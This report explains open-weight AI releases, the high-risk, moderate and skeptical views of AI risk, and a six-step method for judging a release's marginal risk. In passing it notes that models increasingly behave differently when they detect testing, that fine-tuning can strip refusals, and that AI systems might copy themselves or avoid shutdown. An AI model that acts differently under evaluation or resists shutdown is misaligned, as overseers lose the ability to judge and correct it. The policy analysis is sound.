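# Open-weight AI release under high-risk, moderate and skeptical views of AI risk

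## What an open-weight release is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Once the developer has published the weights online, users can run the model without the developer's involvement, on their own servers or on a rented machine in another country. The smallest models run on a laptop. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers' services, and the developers can monitor, limit or withdraw access.

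People in AI policy disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Those who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe mostly oppose it, those who think such a catastrophe very unlikely mostly favor it, and a group in between wants to decide model by model. They disagree about the consequences of publishing weights, which is itself a fairly simple technical step.

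### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is a long calculation that converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every token, or short unit of text, that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token across a large amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Further training on example conversations and on tasks with checkable answers turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and they contain everything the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse some requests.

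Engineers call running the finished model "inference". Each new token requires one pass through the calculation, so inference takes computing power every time someone uses the model. Most of the largest models reduce the computation with a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the 42 billion, but the computer needs enough memory for all 816 billion because the next token may need any of the sub-networks.

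Fine-tuning continues training a model's finished weights on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm, for example, can fine-tune a model on its own contracts. A model's refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of its behavior, so fine-tuning can also remove them. Researchers are still working on tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

### From internal use to full publication

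*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) ranks levels of access to a model from most restricted to most open. At the most restricted level, only the developer's own staff can use the model. At the next, the developer also gives access to selected outside organizations, which is roughly what Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns. The developer can then offer the model to the public through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers. The next step is to release the weights, either under conditions or as an unrestricted download. At the most open level, the developer publishes the weights, training data and code.

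Zhang draws the critical boundary where the weights become publicly available. A conditional release is a weak middle option because it limits access only as long as every recipient keeps the files private.

As OECD's *AI openness* notes, a developer may also publish one part of a model, such as its code, documentation, data sets or weights, and withhold another. The term "open source" is therefore often misleading. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by a researcher who builds such models, reserves the term for weights released with the training data and code that others need to replicate or study the model. The research institute Ai2's OLMo models and EleutherAI's Pythia models meet that standard. Nvidia's Nemotron falls between open weights and open source, because Nvidia releases much but not all of its training data.

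Most well-known releases provide only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases with the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which also wrote the standard definition for software, and found that none included the required description of the training data. Journalists still use the term more loosely. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) applies "open-source" to models for which Meta offers weights. The weights are the finished product, while the data and training code, which the developer usually keeps private, are closer to a blueprint. CNN's *Open vs. closed* nearly reverses this by likening an open-weight model to a blueprint and a closed one to the finished product.

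A license comes with the files. Lambert sorts licenses into permissive ones, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow nearly any use, and custom ones that add conditions. Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute its Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company must sign a separate agreement if it sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. Other licenses forbid certain uses. The terms for Google's first three generations of Gemma models even allowed Google to restrict use remotely, although Google has no means of doing so once someone has downloaded the files. Courts have not tested many of these terms, according to Lambert. The terms probably matter very little to someone planning a crime, though they do matter to a company with lawyers and assets.

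### What changes when the weights go out

Requests to a closed model go to servers that the developer controls. The developer can use a filter to block a request before the model processes it. It can also keep a record of requests, notice when one account keeps rewording a request for the same malicious code, and close that account. If the safeguards have a flaw, the developer can fix it once, and the fix applies to every user's next request. If the model itself proves dangerous, the developer can switch it off.

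That chain is missing when the weights are published. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek offers its V4.1-Flash model under an MIT license on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The user installs vLLM, a free program for running models, and starts it with the model's name. The program loads the weights and answers requests at an address on the user's own machine. DeepSeek does not see those requests and has no account to close. It can post a corrected version, but users don't have to install it, and the old one keeps working with whatever flaws it had.

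The developer also cannot take the model back. Deleting its download page does not remove existing copies, and anyone who has the weights can copy them again. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, four platforms offered the weights for download and seven other companies already ran the model on their API services, not counting anyone who had saved the files privately. Zhang calls such releases irreversible for this reason. No side of the dispute has grounds to deny this as a technical fact, whatever its view of the consequences.

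Some monitoring is still possible after an open-weight release because many people use the model by sending requests to a hosting company instead of downloading it. The company can keep logs and ban customers, much as a closed developer can. But a banned customer can switch to another host or run the model themselves, so hosts' rules are more likely to catch careless users than determined ones.

Since the developer can do nothing after the release, it has to take precautions beforehand. Moonshot AI, for instance, took cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit malicious use. A developer can also delay releasing the weights. Moonshot opened the model as a service on October 23, 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4, which it did. It could still have changed its mind during those twelve days. Because a developer can always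 release weights later but can never take them back, a cautious one has reason to delay when it is unsure. The drawback is that users go without whatever the weights would have given them.

The developer's absence gives users privacy, since a hospital or a defense ministry can run the model on data that it may not send to another company. Users can also fine-tune the weights and keep the result. And they can keep using the same model for as long as they like, which users of a hosted service cannot count on. On September 10, DeepSeek (2026) told paying customers that from September 14 it would send all requests for its older V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash. The company's tests favored the new model, and the new price applied, but a customer who had built a product around V4-Pro's particular behavior got four days' notice. DeepSeek had released V4 openly, so anyone with a copy of the weights and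 the machines to run them could keep using it.

### What a release does not hand over

An open-weight download does not include the computers needed to run the model. At one byte per parameter, a common way of storing weights, Muse Spark Open takes up 816 gigabytes. Meta's recommended desktop setup is two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is just enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1,400 gigabytes, more than the two Mac Studios' combined memory.

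Businesses that serve many users at once need data-center hardware. The standard setup for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash uses eight Nvidia H200 chips, and Nodul, a Russian software company, estimated that renting such a server costs around 4 million rubles a month. Nodul got the model running on two chips by keeping the busiest sub-networks in the chips' own memory and moving the rest to the server's ordinary memory. It estimated the cost of this setup at 400,000 to 500,000 rubles, with the server off at night, according to CNews' *Nodul запустила DeepSeek V4.1 Flash на 2 видеокартах вместо 8* (2026). These are a vendor's figures about its own product, but they show that engineering can cut hardware costs after a release, so a release-day estimate of how many people can afford to run a model may be too low a few months later.

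Smaller models need much less hardware but are less capable. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. Someone with one good computer can therefore run an open model, but a weaker one. Anyone who can pay for a hosted copy can use the large model without owning the hardware.

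Developers usually withhold the training data too. Without it, outsiders can still test how the model behaves and examine its internal calculations, but they cannot easily check whether the data included the answers to a test or trace a strange behavior to the documents that caused it.

Downloading a model's weights also does not give someone the ability to train the next model. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training an earlier model, Kimi K3, much further on tasks from hundreds of fields. To do this, it rebuilt its training software, the simulated environments in which the model practices, and the system that checks those environments for quality. The published weights contain the result of this training but not the software, the environments or the checking system. However, a laboratory that has K3's weights can skip the initial training and use its own computing power to improve the model,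 as Moonshot did.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight AI. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai as Chinese developers that have expanded their reach by releasing open-weight models. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many different models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around for models, so the share in the wider market is likely lower.

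American companies have been returning to open weights. Meta became known for them with its Llama series, which began in 2023. In April 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed, its first model without open weights according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta released open weights again in August with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and in October with the far larger Muse Spark Open. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

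| Developer | Model | Weights published | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | December 2026 | Free, subject to an acceptable-use policy |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Custom, with conditions for large companies |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Custom, with limited commercial terms |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | MIT |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Custom |
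| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

The date for GLM-5.3 comes from Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*; Lambert's timeline lists it in August. Other developers of open-weight models include Alibaba (Qwen), France's Mistral, Nvidia (Nemotron) and Google (Gemma).

The ranking of the best open-weight models changes within weeks. In mid-October, Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and by December Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored higher than it on all seven coding benchmarks in its comparison. Among the eight open-weight models that Amazon compared, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on eight of nine public benchmarks, while Ergo led on the ninth and on Amazon's three internal tests. Amazon has an interest in Ergo doing well, so the results that favor Kimi are more believable than those that favor Ergo.

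The leading American models remain closed: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini. OpenAI and Google publish weights only for models much weaker than their best. Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by a little over four months. Governments could still change which companies publish which models. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring approval to share frontier models abroad, though Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that open-source technology would get automatic approval under the draft.

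Most release decisions therefore concern a particular model, at a time when closed models are usually somewhat better and other open models are already available. The OECD frames the choice as whether publishing the model would make the world better or worse than keeping it closed. A list of the model's possible harmful and beneficial uses does not answer that question, because some of those uses are already possible with a closed service or an older open model.

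## Three views of AI risk and what each wants done

People who disagree about publishing weights usually disagree about how dangerous AI will become, and their views fall roughly into three groups. People with the high-risk view think advanced AI is likely enough to cause a catastrophe that preventing one should take priority. They worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct it. People with the moderate view think a catastrophe is possible but avoidable, and want precautions to depend on what each model can do in tests. People with the skeptical view think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope.

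### The beliefs that separate them

A person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends largely on four other beliefs. One is about how fast AI will progress. Governments and companies will have many chances to notice and correct mistakes if AI takes decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but little chance if it takes only months.

Another question is whether developers can align very capable AI systems, that is, get them to pursue the goals the developers intend. If they can't, such a system is dangerous even in its developer's own data center, and publishing the weights adds to that danger. If they can, most of the remaining danger comes from people who misuse or retrain the systems, so it matters a great deal who has the weights.

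People also disagree about whether defenses can keep up. A model that finds software flaws helps the company that fixes them as well as the criminal who exploits them, so wide access may do more good than harm in cybersecurity. Defending a population against a new pathogen is much harder.

The last belief is about whether rival governments, above all those of the United States and China, can agree on a worldwide limit on AI and check each other's compliance. Such a limit works only if they can. Someone who thinks they can't will expect a national ban on open weights to leave foreign releases untouched.

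People who hold the high-risk view typically expect AI to progress fast, alignment to be hard, and defense to fail in at least one field. They also tend to think states could cooperate if their leaders understood the danger. Skeptics typically expect slow change and workable defenses, and doubt that governments can keep AI capabilities scarce. Moderates are unsure about most of this and hope that testing will warn them in time.

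### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven "concerned" and eleven "skeptical" participants. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in the field.

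Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

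The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final figures differ by a factor of about 170, although the median skeptic had spent 80 hours on the project and members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Some of the changes had little to do with persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

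The groups agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that over the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. They differed most about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

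Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the gap to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

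They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system capable of copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. A few more years of evidence may therefore change people's minds less than either side hopes.

The study is a limited guide to opinion. The researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the 0.12% and 20% figures don't show how many people hold each view. The study had no moderate group. The participants also made their forecasts shortly after GPT-4 appeared, before companies had deployed AI agents that work on long tasks with little supervision.

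### The high-risk case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the strongest version of the high-risk view. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and in 2025 published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, humans will go extinct.

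The high-risk argument is that a model's goals come from its training, and nobody can read them from the weights or edit them by hand. A system that behaves well in training may still have goals its developers didn't intend, and if it is much more capable than they are, they won't get a second attempt at making it safe. MIRI describes extinction as the expected outcome.

A Lawfare review of the book found that its argument left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters particularly for open weights because, if smaller accidents come first, governments will have a chance to respond, including by restricting releases.

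MIRI's policy proposal relies on a weaker premise than the book does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because society accepts no comparable risk from other technologies. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

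Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) into monitored facilities. Countries that refused would face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, members could use force to stop a project.

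The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years from now a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. A fixed limit on computation would therefore become steadily weaker unless governments also stopped people from developing and publishing better training methods.

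Yudkowsky and Soares have their own version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. It has the same limits on training but gives control to a council of fifteen states instead of starting with two. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would count only an effective treaty as success. The Decoder takes this to mean he sees model evaluations and research into models' inner workings as pointless without such a treaty.

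Open release comes fairly low in this ranking because a halt would deal with most of it indirectly. Two well-known open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the permitted maximum of training compute, respectively. Under the agreement, nobody could train a new model on that scale, so there would be no weights from one to release.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using weights that are already public. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them openly released. They would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, which rules out large improvements but not small changes. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so fine-tuning Meta's Muse Spark Open on a million tokens would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1/40,000 of the amount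 that triggers monitoring. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model's 816 gigabytes of weights. A small group could therefore remove the model's refusals and run it without breaking the agreement's limits on training or chips.

Timing matters a great deal to people with the high-risk view. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a system that is dangerous just to run. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. If its weights were public, those controls would have to cover every private machine able to run it.

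Another MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), deals with open release more directly. It compares four futures: an internationally coordinated halt, an American national project, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI, and a continuation of today's light regulation. Barnett and Scher expect light regulation to lead to the open release of highly capable models, which would drastically increase the risk of large-scale attacks, for instance with biological weapons. Light regulation is the only one of the four futures whose misuse risk they rate as high.

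Barnett and Scher doubt that using AI to strengthen society's defenses would be enough, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defenders eventually win. For example, AI could in time help secure all critical software, but systems able to attack that software will probably arrive before the work is finished. These objections are convincing for biology but weaker for fields in which defenders can act as quickly as attackers.

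Putting a halt first has two difficulties. A halt would be burdensome to enforce, since it would involve inspectors in data centers, limits on research and the threat of force. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that no major government currently wants an international agreement to halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. People who accept the danger but don't expect a treaty need another plan.

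### Keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers such a plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They too compare the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons. But they expect states to keep competing and think voluntary pauses by companies can't change that, so they base their strategy on that rivalry.

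Their plan has three parts, the first of which is deterrence. A state that built superintelligence could dominate all the others if it had sole control of it, and could destroy them if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or attacking its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the fear of sabotage could keep every state from racing ahead.

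The second part, non-proliferation, aims to keep AI capabilities that can serve as weapons away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. Developers would protect the weights of their most advanced models from theft and use safeguards to detect and block malicious users. The third part, competitiveness, includes making AI chips at home and adopting AI in the armed forces.

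An open-weight release defeats most of the second part. A developer can't protect weights from theft after offering them for download, and it can't block malicious users from copies it doesn't run. Only the chip controls remain, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore say that open weights make attacks with weapons of mass destruction and on critical infrastructure more likely. Their reasoning applies to models with weaponizable capabilities, so it gives little reason to oppose releasing weak models.

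Barnett and Scher are not convinced by the standoff. They rate its risk of misuse as low but its risk of war as high. It also depends on an awkward level of security, with AI projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but vulnerable enough to spying and sabotage that rival states can see what is happening and stop it. Models whose weights are openly released cannot be kept from terrorists.

### The moderate case for deciding by tests

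Moderates want to know what a particular model can do before they decide who should have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the fullest statement of the evidence they rely on. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wrote it with more than a hundred other experts for a group of over thirty countries and international organizations. The report makes no policy recommendations, but moderates follow its approach, in which precautions depend on evidence about capabilities and no single precaution is enough.

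Bengio and colleagues write that governments may impose costly rules against dangers that never appear if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. One partial answer is for developers to commit in advance to how they will respond if tests show a certain capability. For example, a developer might commit to adding stronger safeguards to a model, or not releasing it, if it can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Many companies now have frameworks of this kind. Further protections are monitoring after release, incident reporting, and preparation outside the AI industry, such as better public health systems.

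The experts weigh the benefits of open weights for researchers and companies that can't afford to build their own models against developers losing the ability to enforce safeguards, trace use and recall models. A moderate concludes that open release should be the norm for models that tests show to be safe even after modification, with stricter evidence required as capabilities grow.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release. Its survey of several countries found large differences in safety practice and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Under the proposal, openness would depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. The paper also proposes investment in technical safeguards and in preparing society.

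The moderate view ranks testing first because so much else depends on it, but testing is also the view's weakest point. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to set limits by capability, and chose computation only because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. Tests of an open-weight model must also anticipate how other people will modify it later with better fine-tuning data and tools.

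A moderate can answer that tests don't have to be perfect to be useful. A developer can leave a margin for error, offer the model as a service first, and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. This works if capabilities grow in small steps, so that developers can learn from one model what to expect from the next, but it may not work if capabilities sometimes jump.

### The skeptical case for resilience

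Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed skeptical account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a capability from its use. Factories took decades to benefit fully from good electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. They expect similar delays with AI, especially in hospitals, power stations and other places where mistakes have serious consequences. Fast progress on benchmarks does not refute this, since their claim is about adoption. But it is less reassuring about crime, because hackers, unlike hospitals, don't have to meet safety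 rules before using a new model.

On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence alone does not give a system power over its surroundings. People decide what an AI system may access, and engineers in other fields already know how to limit, monitor and shut down machines they don't fully trust. They treat catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They also distrust estimates of its probability, because there is no record of similar events to base them on.

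Skeptics see misuse as a real problem but doubt that developers can prevent it by changing the model. Whether a piece of text is harmful often depends on what someone does with it. A request for a persuasive email to a company's staff can look the same whether the sender works in marketing or plans to steal passwords. Skeptics see better defenses in email filters, browsers and secure software, which work no matter which model the attacker used.

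This leads them to oppose non-proliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licenses to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. The policies also leave AI in the hands of a few companies, whose models become single points of failure. If most of the economy runs on three models, a flaw in one can affect a third of it. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce may also be poorly prepared if someone steals the weights or a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model.

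Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience first, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They want governments to help defenders adopt AI, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and improve their own technical expertise. They favor open models as part of this because competition reduces dependence on any one supplier. Many of these measures would also help if the high-risk view were correct, while restrictions designed for superintelligence could do real damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

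The skeptical case for relying on resilience is weakest for rare, extreme harms. Resilience depends on recovery, which is impossible after extinction. It also works best against small, repeated harms, such as fraud or software attacks, because institutions can learn from them. A single engineered pandemic would give institutions much less opportunity to learn. The skeptical case therefore depends on such events being very unlikely, or on barriers outside AI, such as the practical difficulty of laboratory work.

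Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, favors open release more strongly and for different reasons. In a February 2024 interview with TIME, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence and that an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone. He considered the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much greater danger than the other risks under discussion. In 2023 he had also publicly opposed a six-month pause on training the largest models. Meta was then releasing its best models openly, so he was defending his employer's strategy, though his opinions about intelligence don't depend on it.

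### Priorities compared

The table compares how these sources treat six interventions. For the moderate view, Bengio and colleagues supply evidence without recommending policies.

| Intervention | High-risk view | Moderate view | Skeptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | First priority for Scher and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence instead | Conditional: a developer holds back a model if tests show a danger that safeguards don't cover (frameworks described by Bengio and colleagues) | Opposed (LeCun) |
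| Chip controls | Essential, to verify a halt (Scher and colleagues) or to keep chips from rogue actors (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No recommendation (Bengio and colleagues) | Opposed as a form of non-proliferation (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| Pre-release testing | Useful for adjusting limits, but no substitute for them (Scher and colleagues) | First priority; decides how open a release can be (*Beyond the Binary*) | Informative: evidence of dangerous capabilities would change skeptics' forecasts (Rosenberg and colleagues) |
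| Safety research | Necessary, but needs the time that a halt would provide (Scher and colleagues) | High priority, especially better safeguards (*Beyond the Binary*) | Useful when it studies real uses and ways to control deployed systems (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| Resilience spending | Worthwhile but insufficient (Scher and colleagues) | Needed alongside safeguards (*Beyond the Binary*) | First priority (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
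| Open release | Dangerous for highly capable models (Barnett and Scher) | Allowed in tiers, according to demonstrated safety (*Beyond the Binary*) | Favored, as a source of competition (Narayanan and Kapoor) and a check on concentrated power (LeCun) |

The three views conflict most over chip controls and open release, because non-proliferation restricts the access that skeptics want to spread. They conflict least over resilience spending. People with the high-risk view think it is not enough, but none of these sources opposes it.

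### People who do not fit

Many people combine parts of the three views. Scott Alexander, for example, fears a takeover by superintelligent AI and thinks nobody yet knows how to align one. Yet in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he describes himself as neutral on open-weight AI, mainly because he expects smaller disasters to make governments act before the largest ones become possible.

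He was less relaxed in 2016, when he objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work. He assumed then that progress would come from algorithms, so anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. He now thinks that people with the weights can use a model but not improve on it, because training takes so much computing power. This is true of most users, but a laboratory with enough computing power could train published weights further, which is why Scher and colleagues want a cap on such training. Alexander's view of open release shifted because he changed his mind about how AI develops, not about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

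Alexander also reports in Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organizations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights. A few have proposed policies that would rule out such models, but they treat this as collateral damage. MIRI's agreement is an example, since its limits on training aren't aimed at openness but would end the supply of large new open-weight models. Alexander is well connected, but this is his impression rather than a count, and he says he may have missed some groups.

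Even MIRI supports releasing some models openly. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian parliamentarians that openly releasing very powerful models indefinitely could create an unstable world. He added, according to the record at openparliament.ca, that developers should open-source all the models they can that don't pose such risks. A moderate could say the same but would disagree with MIRI about how many future models will pose these risks.

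Mismatches also occur in the other direction. One skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. That participant's forecast fits the skeptical view, but their attitude to precaution is closer to the high-risk view. In 2023 Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, the same as the concerned group's final median, but he leads the report on which moderates rely.

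Wang signed a strategy that counts open-weight AI as a source of risk, and a few months later joined Meta to lead its AI work. Meta has since published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Wang may not have changed his mind, since a company's release decisions also depend on its competitors, its customers and how the particular model performed in tests. His case is a reason not to infer people's beliefs about AI risk from what their employers publish, or the reverse.

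## What one release adds to what is already available

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. For example, a new open-weight model can help a criminal write a phishing email, but so can a closed model, an older open one or examples on the internet.

### The comparison, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security into a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk. Its 25 authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and staff of Meta and Hugging Face, two companies with an interest in open models. One of its worked examples is sexual images of real people made without consent.

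The analyst first names the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. In this case, individuals and online groups use image models to make sexual pictures of people they know or of public figures.

The analyst next establishes how much of this happens without open models. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had used earlier software to produce more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. The analyst then lists the existing defenses. The earlier software ran on ordinary computers and had spread too widely for anyone to withdraw it, but social media platforms could take the pictures down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated removals across platforms.

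The analyst waits until then to look for evidence that open models add harm, and in this case there was plenty. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned model, which people with no technical skill could then use. Developers of closed models could enforce limits on such requests, but users easily got around the limits on open models. Several incidents had already harmed people.

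In the fifth step, the analyst assesses how easily society could defend itself against the added harm. Many image models ran on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping their spread was generally infeasible. They favored action against models tailored to making the pictures and against the pictures' distribution. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future models had strong safeguards, people would keep misusing the old ones and could share the results on anonymous or encrypted platforms.

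Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that defense looked hard. Using the same steps, they rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could search for flaws too, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. But they made that judgment in early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

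They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the procedure and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The harms may be real, but those six studies could not show how much open models contributed to them.

What a new open model adds depends heavily on which existing model it is compared with, so a developer can make almost any release look harmless by choosing a favorable comparison. Compared with an older open model, a new one mainly adds capability. Compared with a stronger closed model, it adds no capability but allows use that nobody monitors or filters. How much that adds depends on how well the closed model's filters work, since users sometimes get past them.

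The procedure does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it covers only known threats. Kapoor and colleagues also deliberately excluded scenarios in which AI takes over. Someone with the high-risk view would consider those scenarios the main danger.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison made on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. It recommends deciding in advance what changes would require a new comparison.

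### Small increases that add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises an objection to judging releases one at a time. Each release may add an acceptably small risk to what is already available, but it also raises the baseline against which the next release is judged.

Small increases in risk could compound over many releases. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of some serious kind of attack is 1% a year, and developers publish any model that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. If every release uses the full allowance, the annual chance after *n* releases is 1% × 1.1ⁿ. If defenders also reduce the risk by a fraction *d* after each release, the annual chance is 1% × (1.1 × (1 − *d*))ⁿ.

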